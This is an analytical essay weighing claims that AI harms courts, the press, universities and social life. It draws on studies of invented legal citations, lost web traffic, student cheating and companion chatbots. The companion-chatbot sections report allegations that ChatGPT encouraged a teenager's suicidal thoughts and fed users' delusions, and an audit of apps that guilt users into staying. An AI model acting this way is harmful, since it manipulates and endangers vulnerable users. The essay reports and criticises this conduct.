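A more serious difficulty is Hartzog and Silbey's treatment of safeguards. They discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to let public bodies use AI as long as a person remains accountable, staff can check the system's work, and it doesn't undermine the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or time will not keep to such rules. They may be right, but their objection depends on incentives, which managers and legislators can change. They give much less evidence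 for their stronger claim that AI harms institutions even in its best uses.

### Expertise, decisions and isolation

The first of Hartzog and Silbey's three mechanisms is the loss of expertise. When an experienced employee hands a job to a successor, the successor learns it and adapts it to new conditions. If software takes over the job, nobody learns it, and the people who used to do it get worse at it. If the software makes mistakes, somebody has to find and correct them. They conclude that the institution loses whether the AI is right or wrong, which makes the claim hard to test because good and bad performance both count as damage. A fairer question is whether the lost skill matters more than the extra work done. Their main evidence is a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, but it did not measure loss of skill.

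The second mechanism is deciding without deliberation. Suppose an insurer uses an AI filter to choose which medical bills to pay. The patient learns that her care costs more, but not whether there was a good reason. The rule that decided her claim is now inside the software, where neither she nor the insurer's staff can easily challenge it. Hartzog and Silbey add that an AI system won't resign in protest or refuse a bad order. Curmudgucation (2026), a blog about education, suggests that this is why some bosses like the idea of AI employees.

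A footnote in the paper mentions a real case in which the Dutch tax authority, using software to pick out risky claims, wrongly accused about 30,000 parents on benefits of fraud and left them with no effective way to contest it. The software was only part of the cause. Dutch law was harsh about small errors, officials applied it rigidly, and judges backed them for years. Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. The case supports the second mechanism better than the insurance example does, but the press and parliament did help stop the abuse, though too late for families who had already lost their savings.

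The third mechanism is isolation. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for the colleague who receives it. Of the people who had received it, 54% thought the sender less creative, 50% less capable and 42% less trustworthy. These opinions harm a team, but a colleague who sent careless work written by hand might lose respect too. The study doesn't show that people who use AI carefully think less of one another. Hartzog and Silbey also argue that chatbots draw people away from friends and neighbours. That claim depends on evidence about how people spend their time.

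### Perlman's question about the baseline

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. His main objection is that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks of each claim "relative to what?" He thinks they are comparing it with ideal institutions, in which courts hold power to account, universities pursue free inquiry and journalists watch over democracy. Real institutions often fall short of that.

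Perlman says this problem affects the paper's analysis of every institution, because comparing AI with an ideal makes some risks look larger than they are and overlooks some benefits. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", but he wants them to examine how bad the existing problems are and when AI might ease them. His best example is legal help, since people who can't afford a lawyer would usually get no help without flawed AI. He recommends sorting good uses of AI from bad ones, and he regards predictions of either doom or utopia as simplifications.

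Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors recommend each other's work. He notes that Suffolk is one of the law schools most enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman disclosed using the chatbot Claude to help draft the response, though neither fact makes the objection wrong. Horwitz finds the objection skilful but somewhat beside the point. He reads Hartzog and Silbey as saying that the danger is so grave and irreversible that society should take precautions before the costs and benefits are known.

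Their argument is strongest on that reading, but it needs a reason to think the damage would be irreversible, and they mostly just assert that it would be. Perlman's position also has a gap, because if the future is as unpredictable as he says, it will be hard to sort the good uses from the bad in advance.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and litigants have been filing documents that cite cases a chatbot made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of these incidents. It lists 574 in American courts in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). Legal Reader also reports an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. In 53% the case did not exist, in 26% the filing misdescribed a real case, and in 20% it contained a false quotation.

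These numbers are small next to the tens of millions of cases that American courts receive each year, but that comparison understates the problem, because most cases end without anyone filing a legal argument and the database includes only errors that somebody noticed. However, some of the increase may come from better checking, since opponents and judges now know to look for invented cases.

Judges have severely punished some lawyers for filing false citations. In a New York trademark case, Judge Katherine Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. His reply to her demand for an explanation contained another false citation, as did a later filing. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case, and in October she awarded the lawyer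 who had reported the false citations $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She punished him for refusing to check his citations, and wrote that the court does not oppose lawyers' use of AI.

Sanctions don't always stop litigants from filing unchecked AI drafts. In another New York case, a court fined a plaintiff and its lawyer in September 2025 and restricted further filings. The plaintiff then filed many more motions, nearly all with signs of unsupervised AI drafting, and even its argument against further sanctions cited invented cases (National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*). In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a Californian lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 after three filings contained fictitious citations (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

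Legal Reader puts all recorded fines for such errors at just over $1.15 million, or about $1,000 for each of the 1,100 American cases since the start of 2025. Penalties for similar errors have ranged from a warning to suspension. The threat of losing a licence to practise didn't apply in the 60% of cases where the filer had no lawyer. Sanctions protect the individual case once someone has spotted the error, but they haven't reduced the number of new errors.

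The most worrying incidents are those where the judge missed the error. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce order that relied on nonexistent cases, and federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings with errors that they later traced to staff use of AI. Other judges, lawyers and litigants caught these mistakes, as appeals and objections are meant to ensure. But few people can afford an appeal, so some such mistakes have probably stood.

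Invented citations are evidence of carelessness more than of the loss of reasoned judgment that Hartzog and Silbey fear most. They imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 because its AI system found a debt, though nobody there can explain how. American law already puts some limits on decisions like this. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score whose formula was a trade secret, but ruled that the score could not determine the sentence and required warnings about its weaknesses. Critics can reasonably doubt that a busy judge will ignore the score once she has seen it. So far, the evidence from the courts suggests that AI is straining them rather than destroying them.

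### Legal help for people without lawyers

The litigants who most often file invented cases are also the people Perlman thinks AI can help. In many American courts, more than 70% of debt-collection suits end in a default judgment, usually because the person sued never responded. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are sued over debts and 30 respond without help. If they all had a chatbot, 20 more might respond, five of them citing an invented case. Judges would see the five bad filings, and the database might record them, but nobody would record the other 15 people who now get a hearing. A count of errors therefore can't settle whether AI has made courts better or worse for people without lawyers.

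The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives three reasons why AI won't make legal help cheaper by default. Professional rules restrict who may offer legal services. When opposing lawyers can both write more, each has more to answer. And people still have to supervise and decide cases at human speed. The newsletter argues that AI's effect could differ drastically depending on how the profession reforms its rules and procedures. A court that simplified its forms and allowed approved AI tools to help people complete them might gain much more than one that only fined people for mistakes.

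### News and reference sites

Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to harm the press by flooding the public with easily produced text, which draws readers' attention away from reliable outlets and includes nonsense that takes far more effort to refute than to produce. They also warn that AI models get worse when developers train them on too much AI output. Experiments confirm that this can happen, though later ones found that keeping the original human writing in the training data largely prevents it.

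Hartzog and Silbey say less about the loss of readers to AI answers, but there is better evidence for that harm. Pew Research Center followed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one. Only 18% of searches produced a summary. If the summaries caused the whole difference, 1,000 searches would have led to about 137 clicks instead of 150, a loss of roughly 8%. The summaries may not have caused all of it, because they tend to appear for simple questions, and people may click less after those anyway. Google has since added summaries to many more searches, so the loss has probably grown.

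The Reuters Institute reported in January 2026, using data from the analytics firm Chartbeat, that Google searches sent news sites about a third fewer visits in November 2025 than a year earlier. AI may not explain the whole drop, because Google also changes how it ranks sites and young people get more of their news from video apps. A news site that relied on search for 30% of its visits would lose about 10% of its audience, and much of the advertising income that came with it.

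Reference sites face the same problem. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that human visits over several months of 2025 were about 8% lower than a year before, and blamed AI answers and social media. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and nearly all of them started as readers. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has declined far more. Economists estimated that activity there fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it or less use for it. By the end of 2025, the site was getting fewer than a tenth as many questions as at its peak, although the decline began years before ChatGPT.

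Programmers still get answers, and many get them faster from a chatbot. But their questions and the replies are no longer public, so other people can't find them and future models can't be trained on them. Stack Overflow is the closest example in this case to an institution that AI has destroyed, and it was a website with a narrow purpose.

Licensing is the main thing slowing publishers' loss of income, and its effect is weak. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that was reportedly worth $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year, which is 0.5% of its annual revenue of about $10 billion. The New York Times reportedly gets $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon, about 1% of its revenue. Local newspapers, which have less to sell and less money for lawsuits, seldom get such deals. Large publishers with loyal subscribers can probably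 adapt, while smaller ones that depend on search traffic and advertising are losing income that licences don't replace.

### Cheating and learning in universities

Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI harms universities in four ways. Students stop doing the thinking they learn from, AI produces average work that crowds out exceptional ideas, researchers shift towards questions they can answer with numbers, and students lose faith in their teachers. As an example of the last, they cite a Northeastern University student who objected that her professor had used ChatGPT to prepare course material. They overstate this case by describing it as AI replacing a professor.

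British universities recorded 5.1 proven cases of cheating with AI per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before, according to figures the Guardian collected. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to about 15 in 2023–24, so some students have probably switched from plagiarism to AI. The true rate of AI cheating is certainly higher. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers under invented students' names, markers failed to flag 94% of them.

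An experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils is a better test of learning. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and the rest had only their books. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books, but 17% lower in an exam without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam.

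The 17% drop is good evidence for the loss of expertise. But the hint-giving version used the same model and removed most of the harm, which counts against the claim that AI damages institutions even when people use it well. The pupils were teenagers practising one subject for a few weeks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a degree course.

According to TaxProf Blog, four law professors at the University of Minnesota found that using AI early in a project did not interfere with students' later understanding of the material. AI improved weak first drafts but made the best ones worse, which matches Hartzog and Silbey's prediction that AI would produce average work. Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose of law school, since the weaker students' clients would benefit but the profession might lose some of its most original arguments.

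Supervised exams are the most effective check on AI in any of the three institutions. Sales of blue books, the booklets American students use for handwritten exams, have risen sharply at several universities. The University of Sydney now separates supervised assessments from those in which students may use AI. A handwritten exam reliably shows what a student can do without help, but it takes more staff time and can't replace a dissertation. Universities are changing how they test students faster than how they teach them, even though the risk to learning is larger than the risk of cheating.

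### Decline before AI

In Jotwell, Horwitz argues that many of the symptoms the paper describes are older than AI, which he calls "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". His main example is from 2020, when New York Times reporters protested about the opinion pages, a separate department. The publisher first gave way to them and later dismissed the opinion editor. Horwitz sees this as a failure to defend roles and hierarchy, years before chatbots were in common use.

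The figures mostly support him. American newspapers employed about 71,000 newsroom staff in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans with high confidence in higher education fell from 57% in 2015 to 36% in 2023, then rose to 42% in 2025 while students were taking up AI in large numbers. Politics strongly influences such answers, so the rise doesn't show that AI helps universities, but it counts against a steady decline caused by AI. Hartzog and Silbey themselves rely on the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Bowling Alone*, which dates the decline of American community life from the 1960s.

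An institution that was already losing staff or trust is less able to repair new damage, so earlier decline makes AI's effect both more dangerous and harder to measure. Institutions have also been adapting to new technology for longer than the paper's conclusion suggests. In a footnote, Hartzog and Silbey describe how commercial databases once offered law schools cheap access if they trained students on those products. Universities responded by building free public collections of law, which people still use. Horwitz warns against plain resistance, citing New York's typesetters, whose strike against computers failed to stop them and helped to close four newspapers.

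Hartzog and Silbey discussed some of these objections in a podcast, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), including the tension between their sweeping diagnosis and modest remedies, and the case for building AI tools for particular institutions instead of using general-purpose ones. If such tools work, as the hint-giving maths tutor seems to, then AI's basic design is not fatal to these institutions. The paper's remedies include tackling inequality, reforming elections, acting locally, and banning practices such as facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data. Those bans might be worth having for other reasons, but they would do nothing about legal briefs that cite invented cases, students who have stopped practising, or newspapers whose readers no longer visit.

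## Companion chatbots and time spent with people

Hartzog and Silbey's claim that chatbots draw people away from friends and neighbours is easier to test than most claims about institutions. Researchers can ask people how often they use an AI companion, how much time they spend with others and how lonely they feel, or pay volunteers to use a companion and see what changes. Psychologists call the suspected effect social displacement: time with a chatbot replaces time with people. It would matter to the collapse argument only if it were widespread and weakened something society relies on, such as families or voluntary groups.

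### How many people use companions

Surveys give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. The Pew Research Center survey of February 2026 found that 4% of American adults used chatbots for companionship, a narrow category. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults that covered companionship, social interaction and emotional support together. A third had used AI for at least one of these in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. A study of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia also counted asking for advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in any four-month period, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

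Teenagers use companions more. Common Sense Media, an American charity, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily (De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). Thirteen per cent of Americans that age is nearly 3 million people. Much of the use was casual, and only 12% had turned to a companion for emotional support.

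Most adults who want company from a chatbot use a general-purpose one. Only 5% in the British survey had used a product designed for companionship. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed 467 people who used AI socially, and three-quarters named a system such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. Counting only people who have downloaded a companion app would therefore miss most of those who use chatbots for company.

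### A year with Character.AI users

Character.AI is a platform where people chat with AI characters, including fictional heroes, romantic partners and therapists. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who used it, and 439 of them answered again about 12 months later. They measured use in three ways. Intensity combined daily time with answers to questions such as whether the user would be sorry to lose the chatbots. They assessed companionship use from people's descriptions of their relationship with the characters, and self-disclosure from how freely people shared personal matters. The well-being score averaged six ratings of life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

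Zhang and colleagues tested two pathways from chatbot use to lower well-being. In the first, heavy users stay heavy users, and their continued use is associated with lower well-being. Effects are in standard deviations (about two-thirds of people are usually within one standard deviation of the average). People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average at the start were typically 0.42 standard deviations above average a year later. Each standard deviation of intensity at that point was associated with well-being 0.08 standard deviations lower, after adjusting for well-being at the start. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.03.

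The second pathway is social displacement. Heavier use at follow-up went with less time spent with people in person, and less time in person went with lower well-being:

| Measure of chatbot use | Use and in-person time | In-person time and well-being | Indirect effect of use on well-being | Association left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
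| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

These effects are small. Well-being scores had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, so an indirect effect of −0.02 standard deviations is about three-hundredths of a point. People reported in-person time on a six-step scale that ran from under 10 minutes a day to over three hours. If their answers varied about as much as their answers on the same scale for chatbot time, the effect of 0.17 standard deviations on in-person time is a quarter of a step. For someone who spends a couple of hours a day with other people, that is about 15 minutes.

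Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that lower in-person interaction mainly explains the link between chatbot use and well-being, but their coefficients suggest it plays a smaller role. For intensity of use, lower in-person interaction accounts for 0.02 of a total association of 0.08, or just under 30% before rounding. The remainder is not statistically significant, meaning only that it can't be distinguished from zero in a sample of 439. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the remaining association was larger and statistically significant, at −0.11 for both intensity and self-disclosure.

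The study also can't show that chatbots caused any of this. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they couldn't measure whether it had fallen. Someone who moved to a new city or fell ill during the year might see fewer people and turn to a chatbot as a result, and the coefficients would look much the same. The researchers simulated possible chatbot use between the two surveys, and its association with well-being stayed negative, but this doesn't make up for the missing first measurement of in-person time.

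Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out. Most had left Prolific, the website where they had been recruited. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were people with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction that uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning, but it can't account for reasons for dropping out that the researchers didn't ask about.

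Of the 439 people who returned, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbots altogether within a year. Among the other 331, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217, so some of those who continued became more attached.

Loneliness may also affect who is harmed. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, users who had few social contacts and sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). These users may have been unhappy before they started using companions, so a fair test has to control who uses them.

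### Experiments with chatbots and without them

The experiments most favourable to AI companions measure loneliness soon after a conversation. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos. Over a week of daily use, the relief recurred each day but did not accumulate. In a separate experiment, texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting daily with a chatbot. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them.

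Longer trials have found little overall effect. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. Halfway through, the Replika group wanted company more, but this difference had disappeared by the end. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger and generally better effects on their relationships.

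*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The trial randomly varied whether participants typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they talked about. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial doesn't show that longer use caused these differences. Everyone used the chatbot, so the trial also can't show how they would have fared without it.

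Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an AI model to make it seek a relationship with the user (warm versions) or avoid one (cold versions) to different degrees. Their British participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, but people grew more attached to them. Sadness when the conversations ended and interest in future AI companionship were each about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than with the cold versions. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern.

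In the newest experiment, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw people in person 0.18 standard deviations more often. Working time did not change measurably. The two-week group was still less lonely two weeks after it could use AI again. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and about 8% of the two-week group mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

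This is the best experimental evidence for social displacement, but it concerns ordinary assistants more than companions, and the study has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while those who gave it up for one day could earn less than $6. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Average well-being and mood did not improve measurably.

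### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict between the studies comes from their different timescales. Talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term and still leave someone lonelier after a year if it replaces time with friends. The trials that found no lasting effect asked volunteers to chat for about ten minutes a day, while the people in the Character.AI study had chosen to use chatbots themselves, and many had done so for more than a year.

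The four-country study, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people whose use had risen tended to feel more isolated after that, a small feedback loop within one person's life. Even modest increases in use made a difference, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. But the result depended on a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people with less connection turned to chatbots more, though using chatbots did not significantly reduce connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

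Other studies' results also depend on what researchers count as loneliness. Sahandi and Banks found that people with closer ties to an AI felt much more cared for by it but differed only slightly in general loneliness. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, similarly reports better mental health but weaker offline relationships. Researchers will probably find a benefit if they ask whether users feel supported, but may find harm if they ask about users' friendships.

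The studies provide good evidence that chatbots give short-term comfort and that some users grow more attached to them. The evidence that chatbots replace time with people is moderate for assistants and weaker for companions, because no trial has randomly assigned people to heavy companion use for a year. Such a trial would be hard to justify ethically.

### Deaths, lawsuits and new rules

Averages are a poor guide to what happens to the people who come to serious harm. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided what part the chatbot had played. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT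 had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Four concerned suicides, and in the other three the plaintiffs alleged that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a breakdown. One of those three, Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe over three weeks that he had discovered a form of mathematics that could break the internet's security. These are allegations, and people in such distress usually have several troubles at once. But some of the recorded conversations contain replies that a competent counsellor would never give.

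OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, so those shares would be about 1.8 million and 840,000 people. These are estimates of how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Around one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year. Chatbots may help some of them, and in one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from taking their own lives.

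The design of companion apps gives clearer grounds for criticism. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when users tried to leave. Some messages accused the user of neglect, and others described the character grabbing the user's wrist. These messages kept people chatting longer. De Freitas argues that they exploit the urge to look after someone who seems upset, so users feel guilty about leaving as well as sorry to lose the comfort.

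Legislators, regulators and companies have begun to set limits on companion chatbots. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companion services to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires similar crisis procedures, requires operators to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and lets injured users sue. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million, partly for failing to check users' ages.

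These safeguards are aimed mainly at children and emergencies. The New York and California laws don't limit how long an adult may use a companion, so they would do little to stop adults from gradually spending less time with other people. Abrupt restrictions can also cause distress. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, users' Reddit posts became sadder and more often described a loss. In a survey De Freitas cites, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

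### From users to a population

The Character.AI results allow a rough estimate of how much companion chatbots could reduce social contact across a country. The estimate assumes that every affected adult loses 15 minutes a day with other people. This is generous, because the figure compares heavier users with average ones and assumes the chatbots caused the whole difference.

| Share of adults affected | Average loss per adult per day |
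|---|---|
| 4%, as in the Pew survey | 0.6 minutes |
| 33%, the share of British adults who had used AI for company or support | 5 minutes |
| Everyone | 15 minutes |

By comparison, the average American's time alone rose from 285 minutes a day in 2003 to 309 in 2019, according to the US government's time-use survey. That 24-minute increase came before companion chatbots were common, and it is 40 times the first figure in the table. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a user withdraws, friends and relatives lose company too. If one non-user also lost a minute for each minute a user lost, the first figure would roughly double, to 1.2 minutes.

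A small average effect can still mean that many people are badly affected. Suppose that displacing time with people lowers well-being by 0.02 standard deviations among the roughly ten million American adults who use chatbots for companionship. If their well-being follows a bell curve, the share below the level that originally marked the unhappiest 5% would rise to about 5.2%, or another 20,000 people. If the full association of 0.08 were causal, the increase would be nearly 90,000. That would be a serious public health problem, but it would barely change a national average, and it is very far from a society that can't provide food or order.

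Ordinary assistants could matter more because so many more people use them. If a quarter of adults used AI as heavily as the people who gave it up for two weeks, and all of them were 0.10 standard deviations lonelier for it, average loneliness would rise by 0.025 standard deviations. If the full 0.08 effect applied to the 4% who use companions, average well-being would shift by only 0.003. Both effects would be much larger with heavier use, and Kirk and colleagues found that among 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, newer ones were steadily more relationship-seeking. But Hedrih reports that social use in the four-country study stayed about level over its 12 months.

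### Birth rates and civic life

Some commentators expect AI partners to reduce births by competing with human partners. Elon Musk, whose company xAI sells a flirtatious AI companion, predicted in August 2025 that such products would increase births. Neither side has data to support its prediction. None of the studies above measured marriages or births as an outcome, and even the oldest began too recently to detect a change in how many children people have over a lifetime.

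The indirect evidence gives little support to the idea that companion chatbots replace human partners. Among the people who kept using Character.AI, only 3.3% described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner in the first survey and 3.6% in the second. In the original sample, 59% had a human partner, and single people were not significantly more likely than others to become heavier users or to keep using the platform. In the four-country study, a break-up typically left people feeling less connected four months later but did not lead them to use chatbots more.

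American fertility fell from 2.12 children per woman in 2007 to 1.66 in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared. If 1% of women of childbearing age chose an AI partner and had no children, when they would otherwise have had the average number, fertility would fall by 1%, from about 1.60 to 1.58. Matching the earlier decline would take a far larger change. Lost factory jobs reduced marriage and births partly by lowering men's earnings, so job loss can reduce births without any effect from chatbots.

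Even a large fall in births would fit poorly with the definition of societal collapse, which requires rapid change. Fewer births now would mean fewer workers and taxpayers 20 or more years later. That would strain pensions and health care, but governments would have years of warning.

The civic claim is more plausible as a mechanism. Zhang and colleagues draw on Robert Putnam's argument that people learn trust and cooperation by taking part in social life, and suggest that a widespread shift to AI companionship could weaken both. They offer this as a possible implication of their findings, and their survey did not ask about voting, volunteering or group membership. Average agreement with "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" was 4.50 out of 7 in the first survey and 3.82 in the second. This difference can't be read as a decline, because the first figure covers all 1,182 people and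 the second covers only the 439 who returned, who had been less happy to begin with.

A little evidence points the other way. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion felt more connected to their university than students who did not. Nationally, the share of Americans who volunteered through an organisation rose from 23% in 2021 to 28% in 2023, as chatbots were spreading. Most of that rise was probably recovery from the pandemic, and the share was still below its 2019 level of 30%. An effect of companions on civic life could show up in national figures like these only if it were much larger than the Character.AI study suggests.

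## What distrust cost during Covid-19

The last step of the collapse argument depends on a trigger that a healthy society would survive and a weakened one would not. Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months, so researchers can compare places where people trusted their government and one another with places where they did not. Kasirzadeh cites the pandemic to show how fast a shock can spread. The pandemic is also good evidence on how many deaths distrust can cause, and on which services keep running when illness, unemployment and isolation arrive together.

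### Trust and infection rates in 177 countries

The widest comparison, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022, in The Lancet), covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used infection estimates modelled from deaths, hospital admissions, reported cases and antibody surveys, rather than reported cases alone, because a country that tests few people finds few infections. It adjusted these estimates for conditions that governments could not readily change, such as winter weather, altitude and national income. It then compared the adjusted rates with 28 other features of each country, including hospital beds, corruption, inequality and trust.

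The measure of trust between people was the share in each country who told the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, that most people can be trusted. The measure of trust in government combined that survey's question about confidence in the government with a similar measure from Gallup.

Countries with more trust in government or more trust between people had fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3% fewer (uncertainty range 24% to 51%) if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. Denmark's levels are higher than those of about three-quarters of countries.

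The study's global estimates are 433 infections per 1,000 people and 3.4 deaths per 1,000 infections, which works out to about 11 million deaths among 7.7 billion people. If deaths had fallen in proportion to infections, the higher trust in government would have saved about 1.5 million lives, and the higher trust between people about 4.6 million. These figures can't be added, because the two kinds of trust may partly reflect the same thing.

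Trust had no visible connection with an infected person's chance of dying, which depended mostly on age. Any benefit therefore came from preventing infections, and vaccination is one likely route, since among richer countries, those with more trust vaccinated more of their people. Trust in science, inequality and populist government showed no significant connection with infections. The collapse argument is mostly about trust in institutions, but trust between ordinary people was more strongly associated with infection rates.

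Official ratings of pandemic preparedness did not predict which countries would do well. The United States ranked first on one of them in 2019. Incomplete records may explain some of this. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that better-prepared countries kept fuller records, which would make them look worse beside countries that missed more of their cases. The Lancet model includes a correction for missing data, but no such correction is perfect.

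### What a correlation between countries can't show

Bollyky and colleagues warn that they did not design the study to find causes. China had an estimated one infection per 1,000 people, and its citizens report high trust in surveys, but its police also sealed off whole cities. A correlation between trust and low infection rates could therefore partly reflect policing. Some governments may also have earned their high trust scores by handling the first wave well, since some of the surveys took place as late as 2021.

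Other differences between countries could produce the same pattern. Trust between people is low where inequality and corruption are high, and people there may be more likely to live in crowded homes or lose pay if they stay home sick. The researchers tested each feature on its own, so they could not distinguish the effect of trust from the effects of these conditions. Their data are also for whole countries, so they don't show whether the distrustful people within each country were the ones who caught the virus.

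About 60% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained. The estimates show that trust could have had a large effect, but they only weakly support the claim that building trust would have prevented two infections in five.

### What false claims do to people who see them

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In September 2020, before any vaccine was available, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues ran a trial with about 8,000 people in Britain and the United States (*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, 2021). In each country, they showed 3,000 people false claims about vaccines that had recently circulated on social media and 1,000 people accurate information. Beforehand, 54.1% of the British participants and 42.5% of the Americans said they would definitely accept a vaccine (Dunning, *Exposure to misinformation could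 make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*). Compared with accurate information, the false claims lowered that share by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

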